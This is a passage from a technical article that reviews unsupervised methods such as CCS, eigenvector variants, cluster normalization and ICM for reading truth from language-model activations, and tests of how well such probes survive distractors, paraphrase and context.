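This is an eigenproblem. The matrix in the brackets has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. The value of the expression above for each eigenvector is its eigenvalue. The solution is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. Standard software computes it directly, so it needs no gradual training or random starting point.

The eigenproblem method matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable, and elsewhere scored between CCS's best and worst runs. On one entailment dataset, CCS scored from 49% to 90% depending on the random start, with a median of 86%, while the eigenproblem method scored 82%. The method therefore removes the dependence on the random start, but its result isn't always better.

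The eigenvalues also help to diagnose a dataset, because one should stand out if the pairs differ in only one respect. One did on the product reviews, but two did on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. The top direction on COPA was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this direction followed how pleasant the answers were. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best CCS run, but they couldn't have known to prefer it from the eigenvalues alone. Other researchers have shown with proofs and experiments that CCS can learn features other than truth.

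### Three directions for truth and polarity

Researchers can use the same approach to look for several features at once. Schouten and Bloem used four versions of each statement about a city, affirmative or negated and naming the correct or an incorrect country. They looked for directions along which the scores of the four versions sum to zero, regardless of which versions are true.

They found three such directions in layer 16 of Llama-2-7b:

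| Statement | Direction 1: truth | Direction 2: truth without "not" | Direction 3: polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | + | + | + |
| "Paris is in Japan" | − | − | + |
| "Paris is not in France" | − | + | − |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | + | − | − |

The first two correspond to Bürger and colleagues' general and polarity-sensitive truth directions, t_G and t_P. Four versions of a statement can differ from each other in at most three independent ways, so finding three directions is not surprising. It is more informative that the differences lay along the same directions for different cities and that each direction matched one of these features rather than a mixture of them.

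Llama-2-7b is also the model in which Bao and colleagues' probes failed on negated statements for all six topics. Yet it has a direction that separates true statements from false ones, whether affirmative or negated, at least for cities.

### Adding paraphrases

If consistency under negation helps to find truth, consistency under rewording might help too. A team at the research group EleutherAI tried this in 2023 with a method called VINC-S. It works with several paraphrases of each statement and combines four goals in one score:

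- the average scores of different statements should vary a lot, which replaces the confidence term;
- paraphrases of one statement should have similar scores;
- the scores of a statement and its negation should be negatively correlated;
- where labels are available, the averages of true and false statements should be far apart.

Each goal has an adjustable weight. As with the previous method, the best direction is an eigenvector, so it needs no gradual training. If only the first and third goals are used, with equal weights, the best direction is the top principal component of the differences.

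The team used the demanding Quirky Models benchmark, whose models are fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on harder questions with Bob in the prompt. A good probe should still identify the correct answer when the model has learned to give a wrong one.

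Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648. Subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones, which uses only labels, gave 0.63, and the top component gave 0.611. Paraphrases may have helped slightly. These averages include layers that may contain little information about the answers, but when the team examined only the earliest informative layer, nearly all versions with the variance goal worked about equally well. The team described the project's empirical side as "largely unsuccessful" but published the method and results.

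EleutherAI found that the negation goal made results worse when averaged over all layers, while the variance goal mattered even though the team had considered it unprincipled. Yet with one wording per statement, the negation goal alone is mathematically the same as the eigenproblem above, which matched CCS on most datasets. Schouten and Bloem used one layer of one model and tested each direction on the kind of statements it came from, whereas EleutherAI tested transfer to harder questions and a misleading context. Negation consistency may therefore be enough to find a direction that works on one dataset, but it may not make that direction any more likely to work elsewhere.

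## Why consistency does not single out truth

CCS assumes that very few features besides truth give a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes/no property of the questions. They also showed that CCS often finds these other properties in practice.

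### Two proofs

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as "1 if the question has an even number of letters". Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability h and the "No" text the probability 1 − h:

- The consistency term is (h + (1 − h) − 1)², which is 0.
- The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h.

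A probe can have a loss of 0 even if it answers every question by counting letters. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, consistent ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and all of them have a loss of 0. A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it.

The other theorem also covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any rule g, we can construct a new probe that follows g on every question. The new probe keeps both of the original probabilities on questions where the original probe's answer agrees with g, and replaces each probability p with 1 − p on the others. Its consistency term is the same as the original's because (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1), and squaring removes the minus sign.

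The confidence term needs a small correction first. The original version, min(p⁺, p⁻)², rewards low probabilities. A probe that had to give every text the same probability would do best with 0.4 instead of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which treats 0 and 1 alike. For a question where the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the change looks like this:

| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Answer | Consistency term | Corrected confidence term | Loss |
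|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85, "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15, "No" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In both rows, the corrected term is the square of the smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. Without the correction, the loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02, so minimizing the original loss favors the changed answer for a reason unrelated to truth.

We already knew that CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups of statements is true. The theorem is stronger because it lets us reverse the answer to one question and leave all the others unchanged.

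Farquhar and colleagues proved that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. A rule about the number of letters is a problem for CCS only if some direction in the activations matches it.

Linearity alone does not guarantee that a consistent direction tracks truth. Suppose a model stored each of d unrelated facts in its own coordinate, with 1 for a text that asserts the fact and −1 for a text that denies it. Any direction whose entries are all 1 or −1 would then give each fact and its denial opposite scores. Only one of these 2^d directions gives every true text a positive score. Real models probably don't store facts like this, but the example shows that whether a consistent direction tracks truth depends on the activations and not on the loss.

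### Random words and other distractions

To find out what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. They used film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage, and texts to sort by topic. The models were T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of it, and Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In each setting they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starts and reported the results for all of them, not just the one with the lowest loss.

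In each contrast pair for the film reviews, one text calls the review "positive" and the other calls it "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. With Chinchilla, every unsupervised method's accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. The top principal component separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did k-means, which sorts the pairs into two clusters. A substantial share of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly. A probe trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

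The effect varied with the task and the model. When Chinchilla sorted texts by topic, truth stood out more than the added word, and the top principal component corresponded to truth. The instruction-tuned T5 was also less affected, although some of its CCS probes still learned the added words.

It is puzzling that this can happen at all. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a direction for "Banana" would give them the same score, and the consistency term would be large. In a separate account of the project, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explain that the probes rely on a combination of two features. Let the label be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let the added word be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The last two columns give the product of label and word:

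| Review | Added word | Truth of "positive" text | Truth of "negative" text | Product, "positive" text | Product, "negative" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | + | − | + | − |
| Favourable | Shed | + | − | − | + |
| Unfavourable | Banana | − | + | + | − |
| Unfavourable | Shed | − | + | − | + |

The product has opposite signs in the two texts of each pair, as truth does. It also averages 0 over the "positive" texts and over the "negative" ones, so centring doesn't remove it. The loss therefore can't distinguish it from truth, and CCS finds whichever is more salient.

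Truth is itself a product of two features. A statement that labels a review positive or negative is true when the label matches the review's sentiment. If label and sentiment are each coded as +1 for positive and −1 for negative, the statement's truth value is their product. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a model may represent such products because later layers can use them. They base this on plots of the activations, and they only speculate about how common such products are.

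In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was clear in the instruction-tuned T5 only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could pass this test without representing anybody's opinion, because it would only have to detect whether the label matches the word the prompt attributes to Alice.

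Their third experiment avoids this problem because the prompt never gives Alice's answer to the final question. Alice sorts texts by topic in three worked examples, but she gives wrong answers for companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give when a new text was about a company, but did well on other topics. The top principal component and k-means mostly remained accurate, and neither T5 model showed the effect clearly. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, couldn't reproduce the effect in three other models.

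Farquhar and colleagues also tried to make CCS find the mistaken beliefs of a political group, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the team still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90 to 95%. But the evidence that CCS picks up a character's beliefs is much weaker than the evidence that it picks up random words.

Small changes to a natural prompt matter too. On questions about common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods became more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and not to fall for myths. This instruction is somewhat relevant, since it helps to define a correct answer. But when Laurito and colleagues repeated the comparison on similar claims with Mistral-7B, a probe trained with labels scored 81% with and without the instruction. The top principal component rose from 66% to 79%, and CCS from 66% to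 73%. The activations contained the information in both cases, and the instruction seems to have made it more salient.

In every case, CCS and the top principal component also agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. The higher agreement supports the view that the consistency term adds little, but it isn't strong evidence on its own, because two good methods would also tend to fail on the same difficult questions.

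### Whether only a few features resemble truth

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, has argued that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth. A model benefits from tracking what is true and what people would say, but it would gain little from working out what one particular person would think about every text. Researchers could then list the candidates and use a little extra information to pick the right one. Ten yes/no facts would be enough even for 1,024 candidates, if each fact halved the list.

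Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be far longer. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in superstitions, and it can represent many more features than its activations have dimensions. The list might also be incomplete, because some candidates may appear only with certain prompts. They concede they have no solid empirical evidence for this, and researchers who expect a short list don't seem to have counted the candidates either.

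Burns also expects that further conditions would exclude the wrong candidates. The obvious conditions to add are the remaining rules of logic, such as those for "and", "or" and entailment.

### What further logical conditions can exclude

If n statements are logically independent, any of the 2ⁿ combinations of truth values is possible. For each combination, the truth tables fix the truth value of every compound. The resulting valuation satisfies every logical condition because we used those conditions to construct it. This includes entailment, since if A entails B, then B is true in every valuation in which A is true.

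All 2ⁿ valuations of n logically independent statements pass every logical test, but only one matches the facts. For 100 statements, there are about 10³⁰ valuations. Allowing probabilities adds even more possibilities, since any weighted average of valuations is also coherent.

Adding conditions to negation consistency does rule out some labellings. For example, three statements A, B and C and their pairwise conjunctions (A and B, A and C, B and C) make six statements, each paired with its negation. Negation consistency alone allows 2⁶ = 64 ways of labelling the six pairs. The rule for conjunction reduces these to 8, because the labels of A, B and C then determine the rest. No other logical condition can reduce the number below 8.

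The 56 labellings that the rule excludes include most of those based on superficial features. If we put "Banana" or "Shed" at random after A, after B and after "A and B", a probe that classifies statements by these words satisfies the rule for conjunction only half the time. Its chance of satisfying the rule on 20 separate conjunctions is about one in a million. A probe that accepts every statement containing a certain word also fails when A contains the word and B doesn't, because it accepts "A and B" but rejects B.

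In a novel about a colony on Mars, "People live on Mars" is true, so "No one lives on Mars" is false and "People live on Mars and Paris is in France" is true. A probe that follows the novel obeys all the rules but is wrong about Mars. The same is true of a probe that follows the opinions of someone who is coherent but mistaken about history, medicine or politics. Farquhar and colleagues agree that new conditions could exclude features like "Banana", but they expect simulated beliefs to satisfy those conditions as well as knowledge does.

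Models' own probabilities violate the consistency rules, as tests of their stated probabilities have shown. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model would have mostly coherent probabilities, because calculating them is so demanding. Strict conditions might therefore count against the model's own knowledge as well as its picture of an ordinary person, whose opinions are seldom coherent, or of a novel, which usually leaves many questions open. A search for the most coherent feature could then reject the model's knowledge and settle on a simple ideology that is easy to keep consistent.

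The statements in a real test are usually not independent, which reduces the number of possible valuations. For example, a test might pair each of ten cities with each of five countries. If each city is in exactly one of those countries, the number of valuations falls from 2⁵⁰ to 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. Reducing it further would require adding facts about geography, which amounts to supplying labels.

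The counting argument is about possible valuations, not the ones a model represents. It shows that adding logical constraints can't choose between coherent candidates, but it doesn't show how many such candidates a model has. If there are only a few, a handful of labels could be enough, provided they come from questions on which the candidates disagree and people know the answers. Such questions may not be available, because a feature for "what experts believe" may match the truth on every question that experts can check and differ from it only on the ones they get wrong.

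In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem of getting a system to report honestly on things people can't observe. They show that correct feedback during training can, under certain circumstances, give the system an incentive to report honestly. But correct feedback is hard to provide for questions beyond human knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues list several findings that would change their minds, including proof that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others. An unsupervised method could then look for that difference instead of consistency.

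### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They first averaged the two activations in each contrast pair. In the film review example, the label and the truth value are opposite in the two texts, so averaging cancels them but keeps the added word, which is the same in both texts. They then used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, ideally into one group for "Banana" and one for "Shed". Finally, they centred the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group.

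The table of signs above shows why this works. Within the "Banana" group, the product of label and word is + for every "positive" text and − for every "negative" one, so centring removes it. Truth varies within the group because half the reviews are favourable, so centring does not remove it.

The results for Mistral-7B, in percent, show a large gain with random words and none with the misconceptions:

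| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion | Misconceptions, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 | 66 |
| CCS with clustering | 77 | 77 | 65 |
| Top principal component | 51 | 68 | 66 |
| Top principal component with clustering | 81 | 69 | 66 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94 | 85 | 81 |

Laurito and colleagues expected no gain in the last column because those prompts contain no added distraction. They also say that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

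The method assumes that the averages contain no information about the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues say needs further study. This is a strong assumption for film reviews. A review's sentiment is the same in both texts of a pair, so it remains in the average just as the added word does. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, every review in a group would have the same correct answer, and centring would remove the information about which answer is true. The method therefore works only if the reviews cluster by the added word and not by sentiment.

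### A polarity check for probes

A different approach is to keep CCS and test the finished probe more thoroughly. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, did this with pairs of one safe and one harmful statement about a group of people. In some pairs, one statement is the negation of the other, and in others it is an independent sentence with an opposing message. Each statement appears with "Yes" and with "No", which gives four probabilities per pair. If s⁺ and s⁻ belong to the safe statement and t⁺ and t⁻ to the harmful one, their contradiction index is

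s⁺t⁺ + s⁻t⁻.

The first measure is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The second, polar consistency, compares s⁺ with t⁻ and s⁻ with t⁺. The two values in each pair should be about equal. Polar consistency becomes negative if the probe's preference depends on whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No".

In one illustration, a probe that clearly classifies the safe statement as true has the probabilities 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89 and an index of 0.17. Exchanging the two statements leaves the formula unchanged, so a probe with the opposite classifications gets the same index. A probe can also have a low index without clearly classifying either statement as true or false. In another illustration, such a probe has the probabilities 0.00, 0.63, 0.07 and 0.21 and an index of only 0.13.

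As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Among the larger models of the 16 they tested, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The difference between negated and independently worded pairs was only 0.07. They conclude that the measures respond to polarity rather than surface patterns.

The control shows that the word "not" matters, but a probe that only detected "not" would give the same result. It would accept the statement without "not" and reject the one with it, which gives a low index, and it would stop working once "ttt" replaced "not". Accuracy is stronger evidence against this explanation, because "not" was about equally common in safe and harmful statements. In the larger models, the probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers. Sadiekh and colleagues present the method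 as a way to evaluate probes, not to improve them.

### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* adds a condition that doesn't come from logic. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. The score of a set is

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To calculate mutual predictability, the method takes each statement in turn, gets the model's probability for its label given all the other labeled statements, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The weight α starts at 50. The contradictions are simple, such as calling two different answers to the same problem correct, or preferring reply A to reply B and also B to A.

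The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on. The finished labels can serve as training data.

ICM clearly beat CCS on school mathematics and common misconceptions, and its accuracy was within about 1 percentage point of that from training on correct labels. In identifying whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, ICM scored 79.7%, training on correct labels scored 80.5%, and people scored about 60%.

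Unlike CCS, the method also uses the model's understanding of the words "True" and "False". When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. A method based on consistency alone would have had no basis for reversing them.

The researchers present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many features are consistent. Their ablations support the idea that it accounts for most of the quality of the labels. Without the penalty for contradictions, the labels for common misconceptions were only moderately worse. But the penalty was essential for comparisons between assistant replies, because without it the search nearly always ended up giving every statement the same label.

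Labels can predict each other without being true. If the labels followed one person's opinions, a model that had read a hundred of them could predict the next one. ICM selects a concept that is salient to the model for the task, which is often, but not necessarily, the right one. In one test with pairs of poems, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on the sun should also be easy to predict from each other, but nothing in the task led the search towards them.

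### Stress tests with realistic complications

Most of these methods did well on convenient data, in which truth stands out, half the answers are "Yes" and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conveniences one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, the top principal component and several ways of prompting, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less compute and labels examples over several rounds with similar accuracy. They also trained a probe on labelled number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", and applied it to the harder tasks.

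The first test added salient distractions to a choice between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This order makes sense if a professor's opinion is the most salient of the three. Cluster normalization didn't noticeably help CCS or the top principal component when the prompt mentioned the professor.

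Natural data caused similar problems. Canavan and colleagues asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. For every method except ensembles of principal components, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. A committed partisan would answer this way, but the probes may only have detected topic or tone. A small model may also encode too little about the facts behind such statements for their truth to stand out. With a prompt about whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness.

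The second test used unbalanced training data, which CCS is known to handle badly. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands that was either safe or malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons didn't learn from these sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS reached 0.75 with that smaller model when trained on balanced data.

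On the mathematics problems, CCS and the top principal component did much worse after training on correct solutions alone, but did as well as with balanced data, or better, after training on incorrect solutions alone. Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising, because centring should remove truth when every solution is wrong. One possible explanation is that some solutions are more obviously wrong than others, and centring doesn't remove this variation. The scoring also helped, because Canavan and colleagues used the better of the two assignments of true and false.

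For the third test, they mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give the mathematics solutions scores near the extremes and the value judgments scores in between. They measured this by the share of total score variance that comes from variation among the mathematics scores. The share is 0.5 if both kinds of statement have the same score distribution, and it approaches 1 if the value judgments all score close to the mathematics average.

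Every unsupervised method had a share below 0.6, as did the probe trained on number comparisons, although some of them had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the average scores for the two kinds of statement are equal, a share of 0.6 means that scores for value judgments vary two-thirds as much as those for mathematics. CCS also wrongly separated value judgments from mathematical statements, and its confidence term does not reward undecided scores.

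Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One added labelled number comparisons to the CCS loss. The other combined up to 256 random probes or principal components, weighting each by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the number comparisons. Both helped in some cases, but no method was reliable on any of the three tests. A vote among probes can only help if most of them don't track the same distracting feature.

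The tests used an artificial mixture of mathematics and politics, and Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, as ICM can. They are most concerned about uses where nobody has the correct labels, such as detecting an AI system's illegal behaviour when people would overlook it. A failure there could go unnoticed for a long time, because every measurement that revealed failures in these tests required labels.

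## Whether the reading survives paraphrase and a change of context

A probe's output should reverse when a statement's truth value reverses and stay the same when only the wording or irrelevant context changes. A test needs both kinds of edit because either requirement is easy to meet alone. A probe that scores every text 0.9 is perfectly stable under paraphrase, and one that flips its output after any edit reverses correctly under every negation.

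To run the test on activations, the tester can either freeze a probe trained on the original texts and apply it to the altered ones, or train a new probe on the altered texts. If the frozen probe fails, the original direction no longer classifies the texts correctly, but the information may lie along another direction, as it often did for negated statements. If the new probe fails too, the information has probably become weaker or harder to extract.

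### Rewording and garbled text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes on every altered set of statements. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and altered the statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), translation into French and Spanish, and negation. They measured how unfamiliar each altered set was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

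For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements from Azaria and Mitchell, the probes and the model's own true/false answers all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All got worse as perplexity rose, and the model's own answers declined fastest. The decline also appeared on exam questions, school science questions and common misconceptions. It was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent for Gemma 3 4B. Restricting the exam questions to those the model answered correctly raised the AUROC but didn't make the decline less steep.

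Haller and colleagues conclude that models judge truth by superficial resemblance to their training text. Some of their results don't fit this well. Translation hardly raised perplexity but reduced the AUROC more than its perplexity would predict, and the exam topics with the most familiar wording weren't the most robust. Garbling a text can also remove information that any reader would need. For example, a typo in the name of a little-known city may stop the model from identifying the city, even if its knowledge of the city doesn't depend on phrasing. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to generate ones that are unusual enough but keep the meaning.

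Negation changed neither the perplexity nor the AUROC of their nonlinear probe, and they take this as evidence that the representations are robust to negation. But a probe retrained on negated statements can use associations in reverse, so the result doesn't show that the same reading works for both affirmative and negated statements.

Two studies applied frozen probes to reworded text, with very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined an "honesty" direction in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the question into another language and back, even though it is a milder change. Something besides wording that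 all the paraphrased sets had in common may therefore have contributed to the drop.

In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), by contrast, a probe for correct answers still had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, about 0.07 lower than without rewording. The difference in wording accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the part of the activations that the probe used. But the rewording only added an opening such as "Simply put" or "To be precise" to an otherwise unchanged answer, so the AUROC fell even on a much easier test than a real paraphrase.

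Shared wording can also make a probe look as if it generalizes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this with a classifier whose only input is short sequences of words. After training on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, it classified only 49% of their Spanish translations correctly, so wording can't explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes did so well on them. When trained on "larger than" alone, it got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because a first number that makes a "larger than" statement true makes a "smaller than" statement false. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's probes got only 7% right for LLaMA-2-13B and 55% for the 70B model.

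### Which contexts should change a verdict

Whether a probe should respond to the surrounding text depends on what it is supposed to read. Suppose the statement is "The museum is open today":

| Text before the statement | Should the estimate of what is true in the world change? | Should the reading of what is true in the text change? |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum has a large collection of clocks." | no | no |
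| "A notice on the museum's door says it is closed today." | yes | yes |
| "In this novel, the museum burned down years ago." | no | yes |
| "Answer every question with the opposite of the truth." | no | no |

The row about clocks is an example of a content-neutral context, which *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) defines as one that stays on topic but neither supports nor contradicts any answer. The columns differ only in the row about the novel, so a tester who includes fiction has to decide in advance which of the two readings the probe should give.

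### Premises that support, contradict or are irrelevant

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measures how a premise changes a probe's output for a later hypothesis. In one prompt about an unseen picture, the premise is that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description, and the hypothesis is that "The children are wet" is also correct. Other prompts use school science questions, with relevant facts as premises.

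The premise effect is the hypothesis's probability after the premise minus its probability without one. Four error scores compare other changes with this effect:

| Score | What comes before the hypothesis | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The premise with its characters replaced by random ones | Any change from the probability without a premise |
| E2 | An unrelated premise | Any change from the probability without a premise |
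| E3 | The premise, marked "incorrect" | A change in the same direction as when it is marked "correct" |
| E4 | The premise, marked "incorrect" | Any difference from when it is marked "correct" |

Suppose the probability is 0.50 without a premise and 0.80 after a supporting one, so the premise effect is 0.30. If the probability is 0.35 after an unrelated premise, E2 is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If it is 0.59 when the supporting premise is marked "incorrect", E3 is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3, and E4 is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. E3 assumes that the model believes what the text asserts, while E4 assumes that it relies on its own opinion of the premise. E3 and E4 sum to at least 1, so no probe can score 0 on both.

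They tested CCS, a variant of it, logistic regression and the difference between the averages of true and false statements. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. These are results for Llama 2 7B on the science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate:

| Probe and training texts | Supporting premise | Same premise, marked "incorrect" | No premise | Contradicting premise | E1 | E2 |
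|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages, no premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Difference of averages, with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Relevant premises shifted the hypothesis's probability in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. But E1 and E2 were also high. A score of 1 means that random characters or an unrelated fact changed the probability as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises lowered both scores to a little over a half.

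The scores may exaggerate the problem, because each is an average of ratios. Suppose an irrelevant premise always shifts the probability by 0.05, while the relevant one shifts it by 0.30 for half the hypotheses and by 0.02 for the rest. The ratios of the irrelevant shift to the relevant one are then 0.17 and 2.5, which average 1.33, even though the relevant premise has about three times the effect on average. Schouten and colleagues removed extreme values before averaging, which reduces this distortion but may not eliminate it.

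On the picture descriptions, logistic regression trained with premises gave the hypothesis 0.90 after a supporting description and 0.81 when the text called that description incorrect. The small drop looks like a failure to process the word "incorrect", though it could be partly reasonable. If "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect, it may be wrong only about the number of children, who are probably still wet.

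To test whether Llama 2 13B uses the direction, they moved the activations at the end of the premise backwards along that direction. The probability of hypotheses that the premise supports fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and the probability of those it contradicts rose. If the model had just copied the shift forward, both probabilities would have fallen. The premise's position along the direction therefore seems to affect what the model infers from the premise, although the effect is modest.

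### Conversations and instructions

Longer contexts can reverse a probe's classifications. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to general questions, working mostly with Gemma 3 27B. When the prompt announced an "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones. They then added opposite-day prompts to the training data and found a direction that these prompts no longer reversed.

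Even this more robust direction reversed in other conversations. In one, an assistant starts by explaining chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe's readings on questions related to the conversation had flipped, while those on general science questions were mostly unchanged. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, whether or not Gemma had written the replies. A science fiction story that the prompt presented as fiction changed the readings much less.

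This pattern fits neither column of the museum table. Role-play about chakras is not evidence about the world, so an estimate of what is true in the world should not have changed. A reading of what is true in the text should have changed to match the science fiction story. The direction seems closer to what the assistant would say in the role it has been playing, and Lampinen and colleagues also suggest role-playing as an explanation.

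*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the difference between activations for true and false answers, with and without context, and compared the directions of the two differences. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the directions were almost at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. Contexts that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than contexts that agreed with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, contradicting contexts also turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. In the two smallest models, however, relevant context often turned it less than random text did. The prompts told the model to support or refute each statement, so some of the difference between activations may reflect that instruction instead of truth.

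Asking for a verdict can also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and found that the best direction for simple facts was nearly at right angles to the best one without the question. Frozen probes did much worse at some layers. But the question also helped probes generalize. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities without an instruction, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. The question doesn't change whether a statement is true, but it makes a verdict useful at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

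### From one task to another

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used three models and seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between sets of factual recall questions but mostly did much worse elsewhere. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, and probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower similarities, none above 0.31, across three sets of questions and five models.

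A low cosine is weak evidence that two probes read different things. Suppose activations vary only in their first number, and two probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, but they rank every text identically. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* corrects for this by giving more weight to directions along which the test data vary. The corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

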